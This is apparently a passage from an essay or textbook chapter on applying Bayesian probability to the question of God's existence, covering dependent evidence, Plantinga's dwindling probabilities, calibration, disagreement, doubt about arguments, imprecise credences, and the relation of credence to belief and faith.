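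Shermer said that his factors gave a 2 per cent probability that God exists, but they give 0.025 per cent. The First Things writer reached 99 per cent, or 62 per cent if he started from 2 per cent. He gave both kinds of evil a factor of 1 because he thinks Alvin Plantinga showed that evil is as possible with God as without him. But a factor of 1 means that evil is equally probable on both views. Evil is compatible with God as long as its probability, if God exists, is above zero.

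The two men's totals differ by a factor of 320,000, although they never differ by more than a factor of 20 on any one fact. Moderate disagreements in the same direction multiply quickly. Richard Dawkins objects, in a passage in Freethought Blogs' *You must be kidding, Mr Unwin* (2006), that the six weightings are Unwin's personal judgements, not measurements. Unwin admits that the number has a subjective element. This is a good reason not to treat 67 per cent as a discovery. But people who give no numbers also rely on personal judgements, and writing the judgements down shows where they disagree. Shermer and the First Things writer differ most on goodness and religious experience, so those are the facts for them to argue about.

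Unwin's 50 per cent starting point causes a further problem. A reader asked the First Things writer whether someone neutral about the Christian God should also be neutral about Allah, Zeus and Loki, and then pick the God with the highest result. The writer said yes. But if at most one of these hypotheses can be true, no more than two can start at 50 per cent, and that would leave nothing for naturalism.

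Unwin treated his six facts as independent, but people often count an answered prayer as a religious experience, so his two factors of 2 may partly come from the same evidence. If religious experience adds nothing once he has counted answered prayers, his result is 50 per cent.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025), in *The problem of dependency*, describe someone who asks two friends, Alex and Jessie, whether there will be a thunderstorm tomorrow. Both say yes, but they may have heard the same radio forecast. Suppose a storm forecast is ten times as probable if a storm is coming as if one is not, and each friend repeats the forecast. Alex's answer has a Bayes factor of 10, and so does Jessie's when taken alone. But anyone who has heard Alex knows what the forecast said, and can be certain of Jessie's answer whether or not a storm is coming. Given Alex's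 answer, Jessie's therefore has a likelihood of 1 on both hypotheses and a Bayes factor of 1. Together the answers have a factor of 10, so if the prior odds of a storm were 1 to 9, the credence should rise to 0.53. Multiplying the two separate factors would wrongly give a factor of 100 and a credence of 0.92.

We can multiply the separate Bayes factors of several pieces of evidence only if the pieces are conditionally independent. This means that under each hypothesis on the list, learning one piece doesn't change the probability of another. The pieces can still be correlated when we don't know which hypothesis is true. If Alex and Jessie each studied the sky on their own, hearing Alex predict a storm would lead us to expect the same from Jessie, but only because Alex's prediction makes a storm more probable.

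People arguing about God can easily count the same evidence twice. A theist may assign one factor to the fact that the universe is fit for life and another to the fact that it has regular laws. But life probably needs regular laws, so given that the universe is fit for life, regular laws are close to certain on naturalism too. An atheist may likewise assign separate factors of 10 to animal pain, predation and parasites. If God has a reason to allow widespread animal pain, that reason may well cover much of the predation and parasitism too, so the factors for those should be smaller.

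Using the number of people who hold a belief as evidence requires the same care. Barnett argues in *Belief Dependence* that if we could have been certain beforehand that twenty thinkers would agree, their agreement should count for no more than a single thinker's opinion. A million people who learned a creed from one church as children therefore provide much less evidence for it than a million who reached it separately. The same is true of a million atheists who grew up under an officially atheist government.

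Dependence between pieces of evidence is usually partial, but even a little can greatly reduce their joint factor. Suppose each of two witnesses has a 0.8 probability of reporting an event if it happened and 0.08 if it did not, so that each report has a factor of 10. If the witnesses are independent, the joint factor is 100. But suppose 0.04 of the 0.08 comes from the chance that they agreed on a false story. Each report on its own still has a factor of 10, but the joint factor is only about 15.

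Timothy and Lydia McGrew use a product of this kind in *The Argument from Miracles* (2009), a defence of the resurrection of Jesus. They give a factor of 100 to the women's reports of an empty tomb and of seeing Jesus, 1,000 to the conversion of Paul, and 1,000 to each of thirteen male witnesses who were willing to die for their testimony. The product is 10⁴⁴. They admit that the thirteen men were almost certainly not independent, since they knew one another and could talk, but they argue that the dependence may strengthen the case. If the story was false and one man's execution would have frightened the others into giving it up, their persistence is more surprising than it would be if they were independent.

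Dependence between witnesses can raise or lower the joint factor. Suppose a truthful witness has a 0.5 probability of standing firm and a liar 0.05, and that after a colleague's execution these figures fall to 0.4 and 0.01 for the second witness. The two witnesses' factors are then 10 and 40, and the joint factor is 400 instead of the 100 that independence would give. However, this example compares truthful witnesses only with liars, and men who sincerely believed something false might stand as firm as men who believed something true.

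The larger problem is that a possible shared cause limits the joint factor, as it did for the crowd at Fatima. If there was a one-in-a-million chance that a single cause produced all the testimony without a resurrection, the joint factor is at most a million. The McGrews also assume that the Gospels record what the disciples claimed, and say their calculation shows little if this is false. A reasoner who isn't sure of that assumption must include her doubt in the likelihood. A factor of 10⁴⁴ would require near-total certainty on both points.

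### Dwindling probabilities

Believers usually want to support a particular creed, which says much more than that God exists. Alvin Plantinga argues in *Warranted Christian Belief* (2000) that historical evidence can't take them that far. He begins with a party. If Paul is 0.9 likely to be there, and Eleonore is 0.9 likely to be there if Paul is, we can say that the probability of Eleonore's being there is at least 0.81. Each further guest whose presence depends on the last one's lowers the figure again. He then builds a similar chain for Christianity, with values he considers generous:

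| Claim, supposing the earlier ones are true | Probability |
|---|---|
| God exists | 0.9 |
| God would reveal something to humankind | 0.9 to 1 |
| Jesus's teachings can sensibly be extended to the central Christian claims | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Jesus rose from the dead | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| God thereby endorsed his teachings | 0.9 |
| The extended teachings are true | 0.7 to 0.9 |

Multiplying the lowest values gives 0.21, and multiplying the midpoints of the ranges gives 0.35. Plantinga calls this the principle of dwindling probabilities. He concludes that someone with only public evidence should be agnostic about Christianity. He does not think this harms Christian belief, because he holds that the Holy Spirit can make such belief reasonable without historical argument.

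Swinburne, whose work Plantinga used as his model, argues in *Response to Plantinga's Argument from "Dwindling Probabilities"* that the product is only a minimum. Christianity could be true even if one of the links is false, so a full calculation must add the probability of those other routes. He also observes that some conclusions of long arguments in history and science are very probable. Combining claims that fit together well lowers the probability only slightly. For example, suppose 90 widgets drawn at random from 100 are all red. If the probability that all 100 are red is 0.9, each of the last ten steps must have a probability of about 0.99, which is not absurd.

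His more important reply is that Plantinga includes all the evidence at the start. If new evidence arrives along with each new claim, the probability of the longer story can rise. The McGrews illustrate this with an email. If you have never heard of Alvin Plantinga, your credence that a philosopher of that name and description exists is low, and your credence that he will write to you today is lower still. Then you get an email from someone who introduces himself in just that way. You should now be confident that he wrote to you, and therefore that he exists. Your credence this morning that he exists does not limit your credence tonight that he wrote.

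The same can happen with God. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person gives God's existence a credence of 0.5 on general evidence, and thinks that God, if he exists, has a 0.01 chance of performing a certain miracle on which a creed depends. Her initial credence in the miracle is then 0.005. She next learns of testimony that has a probability of 0.5 if the miracle happened. The table shows her updated credences for two cases, in which the probability of the testimony if the miracle did not happen is 0.0005 or 0.05.

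| | Before the testimony | After testimony with a factor of 1,000 | After testimony with a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The miracle happened | 0.005 | 0.83 | 0.05 |
| God exists | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.52 |

With the stronger testimony, the probability of the miracle ends at 0.83, well above the earlier 0.50 for God's existence. This is consistent because the probability of God's existence has also risen, to 0.92. A creed that entails God's existence can't be more probable than God's existence at any one time, but that limit changes as evidence comes in. This is why McGrew (2018) says in *Of Generic Gods and Generic Men* that Plantinga confused a prior with a posterior.

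Plantinga is partly right, because if the creed adds claims that the testimony doesn't support directly, their probabilities still multiply. Suppose the person thinks it 0.9 probable that God endorsed the man's teachings by the miracle, and 0.8 probable that the church interpreted them correctly. Her credence in the whole creed is then 0.83 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.60. That is higher than her starting credence in God, but much lower than her credence in the miracle.

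In 2009 the philosopher Thomas Crisp tried to revive Plantinga's argument. He pointed out that the testimony can make a miracle very probable only if it also makes God's existence very probable. But knowing only that some god exists would give us almost no idea whether to expect such testimony. Crisp therefore thought that the testimony's Bayes factor for God's existence was either inscrutable or not far above 1. Even a factor of 2 would raise a credence of 0.5 only to 0.67, and the miracle could not be more probable than God's existence.

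McGrew replies with another example, also about an email, this one from a stranger in Croatia. Someone who had never heard of the country would have no idea how probable it was that a Croatian would write to her about philosophy. She could still conclude from the message that this Croatian exists, because the message would be very improbable if he did not. McGrew adds that we can often see that a ratio is large without knowing the two numbers in it.

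The email is persuasive partly because we already know that people write to strangers, and we have no such record for God. In the example, the probability that God would perform the miracle if he exists was 0.01, and the strong testimony favoured his existence by a factor of about 11, much more than Crisp allowed. If the person instead put that probability at one in a million, the same testimony would leave her credence in the miracle at about 0.0005 and her credence in God almost unchanged at 0.50.

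## Judging whether the resulting credence is calibrated

A person can combine her evidence without arithmetic errors and still end with a credence that is far too high or too low, because the numbers she started from are judgements. Forecasters can test their judgements against what happens, but nobody can do that with the existence of God, so a reasoner has to rely on weaker checks.

### Scoring a forecaster

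A weather forecaster is calibrated if, for example, rain falls on about 70 per cent of the days for which she gives it a credence of 0.7. Meteorologists often use a broader measure called the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between each credence and the truth value (1 for true, 0 for false). A lower score is better.

Suppose that three people forecast rain for ten days. Rain falls on four of the first five days and one of the last five.

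| Forecaster | Credence in rain, days 1 to 5 | Credence in rain, days 6 to 10 | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amina | 0.8 | 0.2 | Yes | 0.16 |
| Ben | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes | 0.25 |
| Chloe | 1 | 0 | No | 0.20 |

Ben is perfectly calibrated, since he forecast a 0.5 chance of rain every day and it rained on half the days, but his forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Chloe scores better than Ben because she can tell wet days from dry ones, but worse than Amina because she is overconfident. Ben's result shows that 0.5 is not a safe answer to every hard question.

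We can't check a credence of 0.7 that God exists by seeing whether the claim is true seven times in ten, because there is only one case. Even learning the answer would tell us little about the person's judgement. Her squared error would be 0.09 if God exists and 0.49 if not, but a lucky guesser could do just as well. John Hick argued in 1960 that life after death could settle the question in favour of theism. But if there is no God and no afterlife, nobody will survive death to learn that theism is false.

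The best substitute is a set of tests that a person with good judgement would probably pass. Passing them doesn't prove that a credence is right, but failing one is a reason to revise it.

### Comparing the numbers with one another

The easiest test is coherence. She can check that her credences add up to 1 and that her final credence follows from the priors and likelihoods she says she accepts. Jäger (2017), in *Religious Experience and the Probability of Theism*, applies this test to Swinburne, drawing on an objection by Winfried Löffler. Swinburne allows that the intrinsic probability of theism may be low, but says the probability that there is no God and all this evidence exists anyway is "very, very much lower", and concludes that theism is about as probable as not before counting religious experience.

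Löffler tried a prior of 0.01 for theism and a likelihood of 0.01 for the evidence on theism, which multiply to 0.0001. If the probability of the evidence without God is also 0.0001, the posterior for theism is 0.5. If that probability is ten times lower, the posterior is 0.91, and if it is a hundred times lower, 0.99. Swinburne's description fits the last case best, which would leave religious experience with almost nothing to add. Swinburne avoids this result by setting the likelihood at one third and the posterior at about one half, but Jäger finds little independent argument for either choice. Anyone whose calculation ends at a comfortable figure should check whether she picked the inputs to reach it.

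Coherence is a weak test, since a conspiracy theorist can have coherent credences. A harder test is to describe the hypotheses differently and see whether the credences stay the same. In a study that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler reported in 1994, students gave an average probability of 58 per cent that a randomly chosen death was from natural causes. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their average estimates added up to 73 per cent. People tend to give a possibility more credence when they see its parts listed.

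Someone may give 0.5 to "God exists" when a friend asks her directly. When she sees the longer list of rivals, she may give 0.15 to omni-theism and 0.15 to all lesser creators together, a total of 0.3. The difference comes from the wording, and she has to decide which answer she stands by. If she can't, she has no grounds for a figure more exact than "between 0.3 and 0.5".

### A record on questions that get answered

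She can also score herself on similar questions that are later answered. For example, scholars sometimes discover who wrote an anonymous text, doctors find out why a patient recovered, and physicists measure quantities that theorists had predicted. If she writes down her credences before the answers are known, she will learn whether she is overconfident. If only 80 per cent of the claims she holds at 0.99 turn out true, her record supports odds of 4 to 1 rather than 99 to 1, and she should distrust her other strong opinions too.

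Experts are often poorly calibrated. For his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected thousands of forecasts from specialists in politics and economics. About 15 per cent of the events they called impossible happened, and roughly a quarter of those they called certain did not. But skill at forecasting elections may not carry over to judging what a perfect being would do, so a good record on other questions is only mild evidence of good judgement about God. A bad record is a stronger warning, because overconfidence in one subject tends to show up in others.

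The reasoner can also check her credence against her own past opinions. If she has changed her mind before, she has good reason to leave room for doing so again. *Religious beliefs and philosophical views* (De Cruz, 2018) surveyed 139 philosophers of religion and found that seventeen had gone from religious belief to atheism or agnosticism and thirteen had gone the other way, so about one in five had changed sides on the question they study. One of them had been a committed Christian as a child, lost her faith during a university course, and was still wondering many years later whether she had needed to give it up.

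### Informed disagreement

David Christensen, a philosopher who works on disagreement, imagines two friends who each work out their share of a restaurant bill in their heads. Both are usually reliable, but one gets $43 and the other $45. Most people think both should become less sure of their answers, since neither has any reason to think the other made the mistake.

Disagreement about God is harder to handle, because it is less clear who counts as equally reliable and the two people may differ at many points. It helps to compare inputs before comparing conclusions. In the worked example that combined a life-permitting universe with suffering, the reasoner put the likelihood of suffering on theism at 0.02 and ended with a credence of 0.03 in theism. Suppose she meets someone just as careful who puts that likelihood at 0.2. If she gives both estimates equal weight, she should use their average,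 0.11. Her credence in theism then rises to about 0.15, and she can trace the change to that one estimate.

Surveys of philosophers show disagreement on a larger scale. In *Philosophers on Philosophy*, Bourget and Chalmers (2023) report on the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, which 1,785 philosophers completed, 23 per cent of those invited. On God, 18.9 per cent accepted or leaned towards theism and 66.9 per cent atheism, while 14.0 per cent gave some other answer. Excluding the "other" answers, 77.8 per cent of philosophers of religion favoured theism, compared with 17.0 per cent of other philosophers. Among those who chose one of the listed explanations of fine-tuning, 73.7 per cent of philosophers of religion chose design, compared with 12.5 per cent of other philosophers.

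One explanation is expertise. The blog What's Wrong with the World (2009), discussing an earlier survey, suggested that philosophers who have studied the arguments in depth understand them best, and so are more likely to conclude that theism is true. Another explanation is selection, since people who already believe in God are more likely to take up the subject.

De Cruz found evidence of selection. When she asked respondents why they had specialised in philosophy of religion, 44 per cent mentioned their upbringing, their religious identity or a religious experience. If expertise explained most of the gap, we would expect many of the theists to be converts. Only 11 of the 85 theists had once been atheists or agnostics, while 12 of the 33 atheists and agnostics had once been believers. The sample was small and made up of volunteers, and it would miss anyone who lost interest in the field after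 losing their faith. Even so, it gives little support to the idea that studying the arguments converts many unbelievers to theism.

Selection may also affect philosophy as a whole. The online essay *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?* argues that students often see philosophy as hostile to religion, so believers are less likely to enter or stay in the field. It adds that a specialist in the philosophy of language may never have studied the arguments about God closely. If both kinds of selection are at work, neither the theist majority among philosophers of religion nor the atheist majority among philosophers in general is strong evidence. If a reasoner thinks that most philosophers of religion would be theists with probability 0.9 whether or not God exists, their majority has a Bayes factor of 1. Suppose she also thinks that most philosophers would be atheists with probability 0.8 if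 there is no God and 0.5 if there is. That majority then favours atheism by a factor of only 1.6.

The surveys raise a more personal worry, that your credence may reflect influences unrelated to the truth. The eleventh-century Muslim thinker al-Ghazali, whom De Cruz quotes, began to question his inherited beliefs when he noticed that Christian children grew up Christian, Jewish children Jewish and Muslim children Muslim. The philosopher Roger White compares such cases to swallowing a pill that raises or lowers your credence at random. He holds that a body of evidence supports only one reasonable response. Permissivists reply that careful people can reasonably weigh the same evidence differently. In the 2020 survey, 70.2 per cent of the philosophers who answered a question on this sided with the permissivists.

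Permissivism doesn't remove the worry about background, because it allows some variation in credences without implying that every influence on them is harmless. A believer can ask which of her probabilities would be different if she had grown up in an atheist family, and an atheist can ask the same about a religious family. If only the prior would be different, she should re-examine her reasons for it. If every likelihood would be different too, her background is affecting her credence more than the evidence is.

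### When the argument itself may be wrong

Some arguments about God end in extremely small probabilities, such as the estimate of 1 in 10¹³⁶ for a life-permitting universe on naturalism. A probability like that holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, studied this problem for catastrophes. Suppose that an expert calculates a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster. If X is the disaster and A is the claim that the expert's argument is sound, then

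P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

The expert has estimated only P(X|A), the probability of disaster if the argument is sound. Suppose we think there is one chance in a thousand that the argument has a serious flaw, and one chance in a thousand of disaster if it does. The chance of disaster is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the expert's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

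Mistakes in published research are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Another study they cite found errors in about 11 per cent of the statistical results it sampled from two leading journals, mostly from rounding and copying.

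They suggest judging an argument's theory, model and calculations separately. For the cosmological constant, the theory is the physics linking the constant to the growth of galaxies, and the model is how belief is spread over the constant's possible values. Suppose a person has a credence of 0.98 that the theory is adequate, 0.97 that the model is adequate if the theory is, and 0.999 that the calculation is right. Multiplying these gives about 0.95, which leaves her with about 5 per cent doubt about the whole argument.

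Suppose that a life-permitting universe has a probability of 10⁻¹²⁰ on naturalism if the argument is sound and 0.5 if it isn't. Her likelihood on naturalism is (0.95 × 10⁻¹²⁰) + (0.05 × 0.5), or 0.025. If the likelihood on theism is 0.5, the Bayes factor is 20. If she were certain the argument was sound, it would be 5 × 10¹¹⁹. The table gives the result for other amounts of doubt.

| Doubt about the argument | Likelihood on naturalism | Bayes factor for theism |
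|---|---|---|
| None | 10⁻¹²⁰ | 5 × 10¹¹⁹ |
| 0.1% | 0.0005 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 0.005 | 100 |
| 5% | 0.025 | 20 |
| 20% | 0.1 | 5 |

Once she has any realistic doubt about the argument, the size of the exponent hardly matters. A naturalist with the same 5 per cent doubt can also reasonably conclude from the existence of life that the argument is probably flawed, because if naturalism is true, life is far more likely to exist if the argument is flawed than if it is sound. But he must have independent reasons for the doubt. If he invented it to escape the conclusion, his reasoning is no better than that of the theist who writes the evidence into her hypothesis.

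The same correction applies to arguments against God, as when doubt about Schellenberg's premises turned his disproof into a moderate Bayes factor. It changes moderate likelihoods only slightly. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the argument is unsound, and the likelihood in that case is again 0.5, a likelihood of 0.1 becomes 0.12.

Ord and colleagues argue that when an estimate is extremely close to zero, a flaw is more likely to mean that the true probability is higher than the estimate, because almost any other value is higher.

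A second argument can reduce the doubt left by the first if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. If two fine-tuning arguments each have an independent 5 per cent chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 0.25 per cent, and the Bayes factor rises from 20 to about 400. But if 4 of the 5 percentage points come from a worry about the method both arguments use to spread belief over a range, adding the second argument raises the factor only to about 25.

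### Why opinions may not converge

Two people who have made all these checks may still disagree widely. Subjective Bayesians hope that updating on shared evidence will bring them together, and some theorems support this. Leonard Savage gave a simple one in 1954. It assumes that neither person has a prior of 0 or 1, that they agree on the likelihoods, that the evidence is an endless series of independent observations, and that these observations have different probabilities under the rival hypotheses. Each person should then be certain that both their credences in the true hypothesis will approach 1.

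Suppose a believer starts with a credence of 0.9 in some hypothesis and a sceptic with 0.01, and each observation favours the hypothesis by a factor of 2. After ten observations the believer is at 0.9999 and the sceptic at 0.91. After twenty they are both above 0.9999. But if the sceptic thinks each observation counts against the hypothesis by the same factor, his credence after ten is about 0.00001, and the two have moved further apart on the same evidence.

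This second case is closer to the debate about God. Theists and naturalists disagree about the likelihoods as well as the priors. Most of the major facts, such as the existence of life and suffering, are already known, and nobody expects an endless series of further facts like them.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a more general theorem in 1962, which does not require people to share likelihoods, only to agree about which events have a probability of zero. But it guarantees agreement only about future observations. A naturalist and someone who believes in a God who made the universe and then left it alone could come to agree about every future sunrise and still disagree about whether there is a God.

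The theorems also don't specify how long convergence takes. Bourget and Chalmers compared the answers of philosophers who answered their surveys in both 2009 and 2020. The share who favoured theism rose from 10.1 to 10.7 per cent, and the share who favoured atheism fell from 78.6 to 77.2 per cent. Some individuals may have moved in opposite directions, but the overall shares barely changed.

### One number or a range

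After allowing for doubt and disagreement, a person may find that she can't defend any exact credence. Huemer qualifies his prior for God's existence with the phrase "to the extent that I have one". Some philosophers think such a person should report a range, such as 0.1 to 0.6, while others think a rational person always has one exact credence, even if it is hard to work out.

James Joyce defends ranges with the example of a coin about whose bias we know nothing. If we spread our belief evenly over every possible bias, we must hold that the probability of fewer than 17 heads in 100 tosses is exactly 17/101, which is 1/606 more than the chance of rolling a one with a fair die. Complete ignorance about the coin doesn't justify such a specific opinion. An exact credence of 0.3 that God exists is also too specific if it comes from guesses that could easily have been different.

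In 2010, Adam Elga used a pair of bets to argue against credences given as ranges. The first bet loses $10 if some claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. The second wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. Someone with an exact credence will want at least one of them, because the first is worth taking at any credence below 0.6 and the second at any credence above 0.4. Someone with a range of 0.1 to 0.8 may see each bet as possibly good and possibly bad, turn down both, and miss the certain $5. Defenders of ranges can reply that she should consider the two choices together. That seems right, but then her range alone does not tell her how to act.

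White's objection, also from 2010, uses a fair coin. Suppose your credence that a certain letter is a forgery ranges from 0.1 to 0.9. A friend who knows the truth covers both faces of the coin and writes "forgery" on one and "genuine" on the other, putting the true word on the heads side. You toss the coin and see "forgery". The coin therefore landed heads if and only if the letter is a forgery, so your credence in heads must now equal your credence in forgery. It spreads from exactly 0.5 to the whole range from 0.1 to 0.9. The same would have happened if you had seen "genuine", so you knew before the toss that you would lose a justified credence in heads. White concludes that you should have had an exact credence in forgery from the start.

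Joyce accepts the odd result because he thinks the toss has tied the coin to a claim you know very little about, so your uncertainty about the letter carries over to the coin. White's alternative, giving 0.5 to any claim we are ignorant about, has the same problem as Unwin's starting point, since several incompatible gods can't all have a probability of 0.5. A workable compromise is to report the range with the inputs that produce each end, and to settle on one figure when a decision requires it.

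### Le Poidevin's argument for agnosticism

A range that runs from well below 0.5 to well above it looks like a reason for agnosticism. Le Poidevin's argument reaches that position without any numbers. In the version that Draper gives in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it runs:

1. We have no firm basis for judging that theism or atheism is intrinsically more probable than the other.
2. We have no firm basis for judging that the total evidence favours one over the other.
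3. So we have no firm basis for judging that either is more probable.
4. So nobody knows that theism is true or that atheism is true.

Le Poidevin defends the first premise by arguing that nobody can show that theism, in his broad sense, is more or less specific than its denial. Draper objects that other factors may also affect intrinsic probability. Le Poidevin could reply that specificity is the only factor everyone accepts.

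To support the second premise, he can argue that the evidence is ambiguous, or that nobody has averaged the likelihoods over every version of atheism. Plantinga would deny this premise because he thinks people have a natural capacity to sense God, like memory, so that belief in God can itself be part of their evidence. An agnostic can reply that memory works reliably in nearly everyone, whereas this supposed sense works occasionally at most, is easy to resist, and isn't needed to explain why people believe.

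Draper mainly replies that the first two steps could be true and the third still false. We may be able to compare theism with one specific version of atheism, such as reductive physicalism, the view that everything mental is at bottom physical, even if we can't compare it with atheism as a whole. Suppose we can judge that theism is at most twice as intrinsically probable as reductive physicalism, and that the evidence favours reductive physicalism by a factor of 100. Reductive physicalism is then at least 50 times as probable as theism, so theism's probability is at most 1/51, or about 0.02.

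Theists can't easily use this method to show that God exists, because a hypothesis can be more probable than one rival and still be improbable. Le Poidevin's premises may therefore rule out knowledge that there is a God without ruling out knowledge that there is none.

Draper's reply depends on whether the factor of 100 has a firm basis. In the earlier sections, the figures for pain favoured naturalism, while those for fine-tuning and consciousness favoured theism. Someone whose combined factor ranges from 100 in favour of physicalism to 10 in favour of theism can't draw Draper's conclusion, and Le Poidevin's agnosticism still fits her position. Draper's low priors argument doesn't need favourable evidence, but it works only if theism's prior probability is far lower than its rival's.

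### Belief

We need a further principle to get from a person's credence in God to whether they believe in God. The simplest is the Lockean thesis, that to believe a claim is to have a credence in it above some threshold. If the threshold is 0.9, someone with a credence of 0.95 in God is a believer, someone at 0.05 is an atheist, and someone at 0.6 suspends judgement.

The philosopher Henry Kyburg raised a problem for this view in 1961. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, your credence that any particular ticket will lose is 0.999. By the Lockean thesis, you believe of each ticket that it will lose. If you also believe whatever follows from your beliefs taken together, you must believe that every ticket will lose, although you know that one will win.

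The problem has a religious version. Suppose a person considers twenty conceptions of God, at most one of which can be true, and gives each a credence of 0.04. Her credence that any given one is false is 0.96, so she believes of each God that it doesn't exist. But her credence that one of the twenty is true is 0.8, so she also thinks there is probably a God.

One solution is to give up the rule that a person should believe whatever follows from all her beliefs together. Another is to say that belief requires more than a high credence. Philosophers are split over whether belief or credence is the basic attitude. In the 2020 survey, 30.6 per cent of those who answered the question chose belief, 31.3 per cent chose credence and 19.5 per cent chose neither. To avoid misunderstanding, a person can first give her credences in specific hypotheses and then say what she would count as believing.

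### Faith

Faith is less closely tied to credence than belief is. Jäger suggests that rational faith may not require a credence in God above 0.5, and finds a similar view in Swinburne's *Faith and Reason*. If so, whether theism is more probable than not matters less to a religious person than *The Existence of God* might lead readers to think. Some active members of religious communities have only middling confidence that God exists, and fideists believe in God while holding that reason leaves the question open.

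People often commit to something they don't think is probable. Suppose a patient has three possible treatments, with a 0.4, a 0.1 and a 0.05 chance of curing her. She may reasonably choose the first and follow it faithfully for years, although she thinks it will probably fail. Similarly, someone who gives one religion a credence of 0.4 and no other religion more than 0.1 might decide to live by the first. Whether that is wise also depends on what she would have to give up and what she hopes to gain.

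The philosopher Lara Buchak adds that faith involves a willingness to act on a claim without first looking for more evidence. A man who hires a detective to follow his wife before he will trust her does not have faith in her. This willingness can be reasonable when further evidence is unlikely to change the decision and waiting would do harm, but it does not make the claim more probable. If the person who lives by her religion with a credence of 0.4 learns something that favours a rival view by a factor of 4, her credence should still fall to about 0.14, whether or not she keeps practising.
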